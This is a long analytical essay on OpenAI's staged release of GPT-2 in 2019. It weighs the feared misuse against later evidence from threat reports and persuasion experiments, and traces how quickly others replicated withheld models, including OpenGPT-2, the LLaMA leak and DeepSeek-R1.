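OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 because its staff worried about misuse by propagandists, spammers and impersonators, the people Brundage, Avin and colleagues had written about a year earlier. The company did not rely on the argument about races, and nobody there suggested that GPT-2 might escape human control. The decision is a good test of the misuse half of the case for withholding, because the full model has been public for seven years, long enough to see what such people do with language models.

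### What GPT-2 could do

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages. To select decent writing without reading every page, the company used only pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many weights and more than ten times as much training data as its predecessor, GPT.

At the time, most researchers trained a program on examples of the task they wanted it to do. OpenAI tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", meaning without training it on any of a test's own data, and it still beat many earlier records. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can guess the last word of a passage, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 8.6, compared with a previous record of 99. A perplexity of 8.6 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.6 equally likely words. People score between 1 and 2. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which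 asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-2 got 70.7% right, compared with a previous best of 63.7% and more than 92% for people. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions a little, but specialised systems did all of this much better.

GPT-2's writing ability worried OpenAI. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more, though getting a good sample usually took a few tries. On subjects that appeared often in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the samples were reasonable, but on technical subjects it could do badly. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its staff had picked the published samples by hand, though it thought they were fairly typical.

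### What OpenAI feared and what it held back

OpenAI named four malicious uses it could imagine for systems like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or fake posts for social media, and producing spam and phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It thought such systems, along with programs that could already fake images, audio and video, were making disinformation cheaper. OpenAI thought the public would have to become more sceptical of what it read online, and suggested that politicians consider penalties for misuse. It gave no dates or probabilities for any of this.

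OpenAI published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions. It withheld the full model's weights, which would have let anyone generate text immediately, and the dataset and training code, which would mainly have saved time for engineers who wanted to build a copy. OpenAI knew that some researchers could build one without this material, and hoped only to limit who would do so first and to gain time.

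The restriction therefore worked best against people with little skill. A spammer who could download and run a model but not train one could use only the smallest version, while a government with good engineers could follow the paper and train its own. OpenAI did not try to keep the method secret, explaining that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field.

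### The norm and the debate OpenAI hoped for

The fifth and sixth expectations, about publication norms and public debate, come from the same announcement. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It was more confident that AI researchers "will eventually need to tackle the issue of publication norms", as biologists and computer security researchers already had. That forecast did not include a prediction that other laboratories would copy OpenAI.

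OpenAI went further in August, predicting that releasing models in stages and sharing them privately with research partners was likely to be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI", particularly for powerful models that generate text or images. This prediction can be checked, because if it was right, later developers of such models should have used both methods.

OpenAI said that withholding the model would give researchers "more time to have a discussion" about what such systems would mean for the world. It also hoped other laboratories would learn from the GPT-2 case and have "more nuanced discussions" about their own releases. The debate it described was mostly among researchers, about what they should publish. It thought government monitoring would provide better evidence for these decisions, and it asked the public only to be more sceptical.

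The only date in the announcement was a promise to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

### Staged release from May to November

When OpenAI released the small model in February, it gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions. It first used the term "staged release" in a May update, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of the company's stance. In November, OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan", which makes the February decision sound more planned than it was.

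| 2019 | Weights in the newly released version | Share of the full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample output from all four versions, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release, model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Program for detecting GPT-2's text |

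OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later restated them.

In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million version carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the full model, and that many groups could already train something similar. It also began sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research. It listed the factors it had considered:

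- how easily different kinds of user could get coherent text from each size;
- how much human help the model needed;
- how likely others were to copy the model and publish it, and how soon;
- evidence of real use, along with experts' guesses about uses nobody could observe;
- demonstrations of what the model could do, such as the program that wrote Amazon reviews;
- demand for the model from people with good uses for it;
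- advice from experts and others with a stake in the decision.

These factors are sensible, but OpenAI did not say how it weighed them or what result would have stopped the next release, so an outsider could not have used the list to predict its decision.

OpenAI released the half-size GPT-2 model in August even though it reported that readers found GPT-2's text convincing and that software could not detect it reliably. The company said the first finding had made it generally more cautious. MIT Technology Review explained that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use and several good uses, including completing programmers' code, correcting grammar and developing systems to answer medical questions. By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. The company planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the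 half-size version changed its mind.

In November, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, partly to help researchers detect its output. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had still followed its staged release plan to give the field a test case of the complete process.

### How convincing readers found the text

Four outside groups studied the model for OpenAI during these months. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of it. Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies carried out the two studies most relevant to OpenAI's fears.

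Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell showed people news articles and asked whether they were credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. To imitate a real disinformation operation, a person generated samples with GPT-2 and periodically selected some to show to readers, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

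For the November release, the Cornell researchers compared three sizes of the model. People gave text from the version with 355 million weights an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-weight version and 6.91 for the full version. Each version has about twice as many weights as the one before. The first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to release the full model.

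A weakness of that reasoning is that a developer that compares each version only with the previous one may never find a step large enough to stop at, even if the steps add up to a large increase. In this case the total increase was small, at 0.84 points between the version with 355 million weights and the one with 1.5 billion. But a developer using staged release for a more dangerous model would need to judge the total risk as well as the latest increase.

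Propaganda also has to persuade readers, as well as look real. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported three experiments with stories generated by GPT-2. They compared readers' perceptions of generated text and an original news story, examined how readers' political allegiances affected their reactions, and compared model sizes. Readers were largely unable to tell the generated stories from human ones. Their political allegiances affected which stories they found credible, but reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. Brundage worked for OpenAI, which had given the Cornell researchers early access under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds.

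Kreps and McCain did not think this settled the matter. In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, they pointed out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, a major source of disinformation in the 2016 American election, had tried to harden people's existing attitudes rather than change them. They added that a propagandist could produce so much noise that citizens stopped listening to the news. They had also found that readers noticed grammatical and factual mistakes in GPT-2's articles and still thought they were authentic. These are fair objections, since an experiment in which people read one story cannot measure what years of such stories would do to their trust in the news.

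### Why 95% accuracy is too low

If platforms could recognise machine-written text, it would matter less who had the model. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI said this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

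Because most text online comes from people, a detector that is 95% accurate on both human and machine-written posts can still flag more human posts than machine-written ones. Suppose a site receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written. The detector will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it will also wrongly flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so only 16% of the posts it flags will be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy that share rises to 91%, and with 99.99% it rises to 99%.

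OpenAI expected the problem to get worse. Text from larger models was harder to classify, fine-tuning made a model's output harder to recognise, and anyone with the detector could use it to practise evading detection. The company still published the detector because it would also help researchers. It recommended that platforms combine detectors with human judgment and information about who had posted the text, and it called for better public education.

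### Extremist propaganda and the search for real misuse

Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremists could use GPT-2. They fine-tuned copies of the model on writing from four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism), and the copies could generate propaganda for each. Detection software did not identify this text accurately, but its results could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that a machine had written a set of posts.

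The center's 2020 paper *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* calls GPT-2 the frontier of a new threat, able to produce text faster and more easily than the human staff of a troll farm, but also describes how awkward it was to fine-tune. Without state-of-the-art computers, fine-tuning took hours, and the resulting models were brittle. A model fine-tuned for white supremacist text could not easily switch to Islamist text, so a group that wanted several kinds of propaganda would need several models. The Middlebury researchers had shown that misuse was possible, but not whether anyone would go to the trouble.

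OpenAI looked for people who were trying to misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible misusers by skill: people with few skills or resources, people able to program a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. OpenAI could monitor the first two to some extent because they talk in online forums, but government groups are much harder to observe. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It admitted that it could not know of every threat and that determined groups could build a similar model themselves.

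### What propagandists and fraudsters do with language models now

Evidence of real misuse is much better in 2026, mainly because so many people now use models that run on a company's servers. OpenAI can see what customers ask ChatGPT to do, and it has published reports on malicious users since 2024. Together, these reports cover most of the misuse it feared in 2019.

Fraud and spam appear in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), whose ten cases include a job scam probably run from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes impersonation by the users of one set of accounts, who invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an online influencer's criticism of the United States. They also had ChatGPT edit reports on their own work and write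 code for logging in to several social media platforms automatically. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the company banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, for trying to influence American arguments about AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of Russian accounts that the company banned in August. They promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community and says it is based in Israel.

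These operations still depend on older methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious users typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages. A refusal by one model may therefore achieve little. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was making a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. That effort plainly involved many people and a lot of money, regardless of what ChatGPT agreed to write.

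The reports are poor evidence of how much misuse there is, because OpenAI chooses the cases, has a commercial interest in showing that it catches people, and cannot see anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The reports do show that the kinds of misuse OpenAI named in 2019 are real. It is harder to tell from a list of banned accounts whether the propaganda changes anyone's mind.

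### What the persuasion experiments add

Researchers have measured persuasion more directly and found that today's models are extremely persuasive in controlled conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

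AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people hired online, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the same AI, they did slightly better but still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI.

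The AI seems to have won mostly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers.

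Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied something closer to the deception OpenAI had feared. They had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. However, later corrections reversed the increase, and a simple instruction to say only accurate things made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. People who had heard the case for a conspiracy also spread it very little when asked to write mock social media posts.

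In all these experiments, the participants had agreed to hold a conversation. A propagandist first has to find people who will listen, and may have to hide the conversation's purpose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used an ordinary chatbot, while others used one secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion, as in a conversation about the economy. Finally, some users of the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

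Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert campaign would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the open conversation would move them to about the 64th. The researchers chose basic income because few people have strong or partisan feelings about it, which should have made persuasion easier. Covert persuasion might have even less effect on a subject people care about.

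This is the best evidence so far that laboratory results exaggerate the danger, but it covers one policy and one method. Eight weeks of hints from a chatbot are different from thousands of fake accounts that make an unpopular opinion look common. Tadepalli (2026) looked more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and found no evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies carries over to the real world. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon made a milder argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), that being able to persuade may be easier than turning that ability into real influence.

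Fraud differs from political persuasion because it can succeed without changing the average person's mind. A scammer who sends a million messages needs only a few replies, so cheaper messages mean more profit even if nearly everyone ignores them. The experiments on political persuasion therefore give little reason to worry less about the spam and phishing on OpenAI's list.

### Jack Clark's verdict on the forecast

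Jack Clark, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, assessed it five years later in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*. Clark (2024) concluded that every malicious use on the list had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out much later. He also thought the effects had been less significant than he and his colleagues expected, writing that "the internet still has integrity".

He thought the announcement had missed the most disruptive use of language models, which was mass-producing low-quality text to make money online. Even people with no interest in propaganda have a reason to do this, because the text is cheap to produce and websites can earn money from it.

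Clark thought he and his colleagues had misjudged the timing because they had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, and so imagined an opponent with their own skills and resources. Very few such organisations exist, even among intelligence agencies. Most people who want to misuse a model will do it only when it is easy, and in Clark's view abuse grew after products like ChatGPT made the technology simple to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had not tested more of its claims. It had compared generated news with real news, but it warned about impersonation without running an experiment on it.

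Clark doubted that OpenAI could have kept models of GPT-2's ability scarce for long. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019, doubling an outside estimate to be safe, and at most $500 in 2024. He argued that nobody can control something that becomes 200 times cheaper in five years. He still stood by the advice that governments should monitor what AI can do and how it affects society, and he had spent much of the intervening time promoting it.

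His verdict deserves some weight because it counts against his own earlier work. But he had become increasingly opposed to proposals such as requiring a licence to develop AI, and a story about safety experts who worried too soon supports that position. By 2024 he was also at Anthropic, a company that such rules would cover. Still, the threat reports and experiments of the following two years mostly support his factual claims.

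### Why so little harm appeared in 2019

OpenAI found no misuse of GPT-2 during the nine months of staged release. There are three possible explanations, and the lesson of the episode depends on which is correct.

The delay alone probably does not explain why the predicted misuse did not come sooner. If only the delay had been holding misusers back, they should have appeared after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. According to Clark, the misuse came years later, with other models. Kreps and McCain credited OpenAI with using the time to monitor the model and put safeguards in place, but the main technical safeguard was a detector that OpenAI considered too inaccurate to use alone. The delay also could do little to stop the most capable misusers, who could have trained their own copy.

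**The model was too weak to be useful.** Most of the evidence fits this explanation. GPT-2 changed the kind of human labour that limits propaganda, rather than removing that labour as those who were alarmed had assumed. On its best subjects about half the samples were usable, so an operator had to read two articles on average for every one they posted, and more on unfamiliar subjects. A group that wanted a particular slant also had to spend hours fine-tuning the model. A person who writes short, angry posts for a living may well be quicker. OpenAI thought in November that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

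The Cornell results are consistent with this. GPT-2's articles could fool readers, but people had long written convincing lies without help, so fooling readers was not the hard part of propaganda. To be useful for propaganda, the model had to save its users time or money, and it saved them little of either.

**People may have misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing.** OpenAI could not see what people did with a model on their own computers, and governments do not discuss their plans in public forums. The more likely OpenAI was to notice misuse, the more reassuring it is that it found none. Suppose the probability of serious misuse was 50% beforehand. If OpenAI had an 80% chance of spotting it, finding nothing should lower that probability to 17%. If OpenAI had only a 20% chance, the probability falls just to 44%. The 80% figure may be closer for spammers who talk in forums, and the 20% figure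 is surely closer for intelligence agencies.

Some hidden misuse of GPT-2 is therefore quite likely, but it probably had little effect. When OpenAI was later able to observe propagandists using far better models, it found that AI was one of several tools they used. Others are unlikely to have secretly achieved more with GPT-2.

The delay probably prevented very little misuse, but it is still defensible as a way to learn. Nobody knew in February 2019 whether the fears were right, and OpenAI could not have taken the weights back once it released them. Releasing a smaller version first let the company see what people did with it while it could still change course. Researchers and other users lost some months with the full model, including time for work on detection, which OpenAI itself said the model would help. Solaiman later wrote that serious study of a model's social effects generally takes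 weeks or months, and sometimes years, so a nine-month delay was not excessive for that purpose.

Learning from each stage of a release works only if danger grows gradually with model size. If a model suddenly becomes useful to criminals as it grows, the harmless record of a half-size version is weak evidence about the full one. The full GPT-2 turned out to be only slightly more convincing than the half-size version, and the method looked sound. But OpenAI changed only the model's size between stages. If Clark is right that abuse grew when models became easy to use, the stages tested the wrong variable, and the real change in risk came when companies put much stronger models behind a simple chat window and opened them to the public.

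## How long a withheld model stays out of others' hands

Withholding a model gains its developer only the time others need to build and publish something similar, a period called the replication lag. OpenAI never expected this lag to be long for GPT-2, and by November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had rejected "security through obscurity" as a strategy for GPT-2. OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, so motivated people could build the full one themselves.

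Before OpenAI announced GPT-2, its staff also did not know whether or when other laboratories would publish similar systems. Afterwards they mostly failed to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got, because researchers tend to keep results private until they publish a paper. OpenAI said in August that it often did not know whom to ask at another organisation, and that such conversations meant talking candidly about proprietary systems.

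### What a copy requires

To match a withheld model, a developer needs training data, skilled staff, computing power and knowledge of how the model works. GPT-2's method was public, and Howard pointed out at the time that the main novelty was its scale. He tried to guess how much computing power GPT-2 had needed by looking at its predecessor, GPT, which OpenAI trained for a month on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most developers use for AI.

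The best evidence on which resource is scarcest comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It examined GPT-3, the much larger model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and eight similar models. Computing power was the biggest obstacle to building one, followed by expertise. An average project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, and about 31 times as much as it would have cost to collect GPT-3's raw data. Ideas were rarely an obstacle, since researchers had published most of them.

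Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up copying of the model more than anything else, including donated computing power and free software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and machines, but had lacked evidence that such a large model would be so useful. A developer that announces a model but withholds the files therefore still gives its best-equipped rivals the information they most need.

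A rival can avoid much of this work by obtaining leaked weights or by distillation, which means training on a hosted model's answers.

Even when several developers can copy a withheld model, outsiders have to wait until one of them publishes a copy. In 2019 several groups could match GPT-2 within months, so the wait depended mostly on whether any of them wanted to release their version.

### Connor Leahy's copy

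Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced in 2019 that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish his version on 1 July. Google had given him free use of its AI chips through a programme for researchers. He trained the model for about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's, and estimated that he spent 200 hours on the project and €600 to €800 on other computing.

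Leahy defended his plan in a long essay, arguing that the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation, and asked readers to try to change his mind. Clark and two other OpenAI researchers talked to him for an hour. He came away reassured that the company had thought hard about its decision, but he still meant to publish.

Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded Leahy with an argument that hardly depended on GPT-2. Shlegeris said that somebody would someday build a truly dangerous system, and that AI researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. Researchers who delayed a release to check its risks should not have to fear ridicule or losing their lead to someone less careful. Leahy decided that publishing would undermine such a norm, though he kept most of his original opinions about GPT-2 itself. As Solaiman and colleagues recorded, discussion had stopped a release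 without settling whether the model was dangerous.

The copy also turned out to be poor. Leahy had let test data mix with his training data and had judged the model by samples from a half-trained version. When he measured it again with OpenAI's help, its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 and 99 for the best program before GPT-2. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

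By withholding his model, Leahy therefore kept very little from the public, although he thought someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better one. He had a published method and more than enough computing power, but differences in the training settings still spoiled the result. Krakovna had predicted this kind of difficulty in 2016, when she ranked papers as less dangerous than code.

### OpenGPT-2 and Megatron

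Others soon built their own version of GPT-2. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues announced one with 1.5 billion weights in *OpenGPT-2* and published it for anyone to download. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied the computing power.

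They rebuilt OpenAI's Reddit-based dataset from its description, removing duplicates and very short documents. They adapted their training code from Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and reused the tokenizer that OpenAI had released with its small models. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They contacted OpenAI several times to clarify details, without success.

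The students wanted to show that GPT-2 was too easy to copy for OpenAI's delay to keep it out of others' hands. If two beginners could copy it, so could many other people. They also argued that publishing would help defenders, because Grover's developers had found that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. On this view, the delay mostly affected people who would have used the model well.

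Their success owed a lot to material that others had given away. Rethink Priorities uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way the spread of datasets, small models, software and methods makes it easier to build a withheld model. OpenAI's staged release contributed to the cascade that helped others build its model before the release was complete.

By August 2019, the chip company Nvidia had trained Megatron, a model of the same type as GPT-2 with 8.3 billion weights. Nvidia's *MegatronLM* reports that the model was 5.6 times the size of GPT-2 and was trained on 512 GPUs. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Megatron was correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-2. OpenAI was therefore still withholding a model that was no longer the largest or the best of its type. Nvidia also published its code, so other companies with enough GPUs could follow its method.

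Bostrom's argument about reckless developers also applies to publishing. A withheld model stays unavailable to the public only while every group that can replicate it chooses not to release its copy. Suppose five groups had replicated GPT-2, and each independently had an 80% chance of keeping its copy private. The chance that all five would do so is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten groups, it is 11%.

### GPT-3's two years

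GPT-3 stayed out of others' hands for much longer because it was too large and expensive for two students to reproduce with a week of donated computing. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, the total was about $49 million.

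Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the original. It supplied the weights to researchers on request. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had co-founded in 2020, had also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded. As of late 2022, Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that every known model of this kind had come from a company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included one.

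Cost explains only part of the delay. DeepMind had produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020. If it had published Gopher's weights at once, the lag would have been seven months. Outsiders waited another 16 months because DeepMind chose not to release them. So few organisations could afford to build a model like GPT-3 in 2020 that their private decisions greatly affected how long outsiders waited, whereas one willing group had been enough to end GPT-2's scarcity in 2019.

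By the time Meta trained OPT, a final run cost about $1.7 million, and 11 core staff did the work instead of 25. Newer chips accounted for much of the saving. Other developers soon followed with BLOOM and GLM-130B, two more models roughly like GPT-3. In November 2022, Rethink Priorities was still 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model indisputably better than GPT-3.

### The LLaMA leak

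Rethink Priorities left leaks and espionage out of its study because neither seemed to have mattered so far. A leak did matter a few months later, when a 4chan user posted a link to LLaMA's weights on 3 March 2023. The files were on a file-sharing network in which every downloader can pass them on, so Meta had no central copy to remove and its takedown requests achieved little.

In Meta's own tests, the version of LLaMA with 13 billion weights had beaten GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. The leak made this model available to everyone, and it was small enough to run on ordinary equipment. Within about a week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smallest version of LLaMA on a laptop.

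In mid-March, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples that they had generated with one of OpenAI's models. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much as a commercial chatbot did. It cost them less than $600, as Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. They had obtained LLaMA with Meta's permission, but they published their data and code, so anyone with the leaked files could do the same. Hobbyists could now combine the leaked model with distillation from OpenAI's model to get an instruction-following model that neither company had offered them.

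In June two American senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risks before sharing LLaMA. Meta still released Llama 2 in July to nearly anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses.

Nobody used the leaked LLaMA weights to catch up with the leading developer, OpenAI, which launched GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. Having LLaMA on their laptops did not bring people any closer to building a model like GPT-4.

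### Reasoning models and the lag in months

OpenAI's next big advance spread much faster. On 12 September 2024 it released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The full o1 followed in December. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after the preview and about a month after the full version. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

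A model counts as comparable here if it does about as well as the withheld one on standard tests and people outside the company can obtain its weights. How strictly the second condition is applied makes a large difference for GPT-3.

| Withheld model | Announced | Comparable model | Who could get the weights | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version) | 14 February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | Anyone | 6 months |
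| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Researchers, on request | 23 months |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | LLaMA, March 2023 | Anyone, through the leak | 33 months |
| o1 (preview) | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Anyone | 4 months |

OpenAI published GPT-2 itself in November 2019, so the Brown students shortened the public's wait from nine months to six.

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and each case depended on a few companies' choices. Broader estimates compare many models. *How far behind are open models?* sets a series of scores for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each score is the number of months between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, if a closed model first reached 50% in January and an open one in May, the lag at that score is four months.

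The best general estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index. In October 2025, it put the average lag of open models behind the best closed models at three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly longer lag for January to May 2026, with a difference in scores similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

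This lag measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes it from the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. The two can differ a lot just after a leader has made a sudden advance. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, thinks the gap repeatedly widens when one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then narrows as the others work out what it did.

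The lag is longer for hacking, the skill that matters most to current arguments about withholding. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network attacks. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. FutureSearch cites an American government test that put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind.

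FutureSearch suggests that the gap looks wider on less public benchmarks. Some developers may train their models to do well on well-known tests, which would explain the difference and mean that four months underestimates the real lag. AISI also warned that its figures could not show how soon open-weight models would match the large advances in hacking that closed models made in April 2026.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest models to fix their systems before everyone has the same abilities without the safeguards. A few months may be enough to fix a particular program, but a model half a year behind the best can still be useful to a criminal. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

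### The price of training a GPT-2

Each year, the cost of computing power does less to stop others from reproducing a withheld model, because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calculated how much the cost had fallen for GPT-2 in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours, which comes to about $43,000 at the 2019 price of $8 per chip per hour. That is close to the Brown students' figure.

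In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that slightly beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. The run took three hours on eight modern GPUs and cost about $73. The cost of training a model at this level had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or a factor of 2.5 per year. The new model differs from GPT-2 in design, so the comparison is between models of similar ability.

Some sources, such as Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), put the cost of reproducing GPT-2 at $20, but that figure comes from training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI never withheld.

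The cost of training a model like GPT-3 fell at a similar rate, by a factor of seven in the two years before OPT. If the cost of a $100 million model also fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, a comparable one would cost about $1 million after five years. Nobody knows whether the rate will hold for the largest models. Even if it does, costs fall too slowly to explain a lag of four months. The lag is that short because several companies can already afford to train models nearly as good as the leading ones, and some of them publish the weights.

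### Using a model and matching its maker

Before 2020, Alexander and Yudkowsky expected a leak to let others take over the leading project's position. Alexander revised his view in 2026, in a closing note to *Open Questions On Open Weights* on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that he and other critics of OpenAI's early openness "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet" and had imagined AI as algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained them to become a leading laboratory. He argued that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it.

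The history since 2019 mostly supports him. After LLaMA leaked, thousands of people used it, but no new rival to OpenAI emerged. Rethink Priorities had found a similar pattern in 2022. Hundreds or thousands of people could run a model like GPT-3 on their own, but only well-funded organisations had built one. Running BLOOM for a day, long enough to generate 150 million words, cost about $240.

Hibbard raised the issue of computing power against Alexander's essay in 2016, and Bostrom made a similar point in 2017, so Alexander is too generous to the early critics when he says they did not know about it. Almost everyone underestimated how large differences in computing power would become. Alexander's villain already owned a supercomputer, which seemed a minor detail in 2015 but would now be the most expensive part of the scenario.

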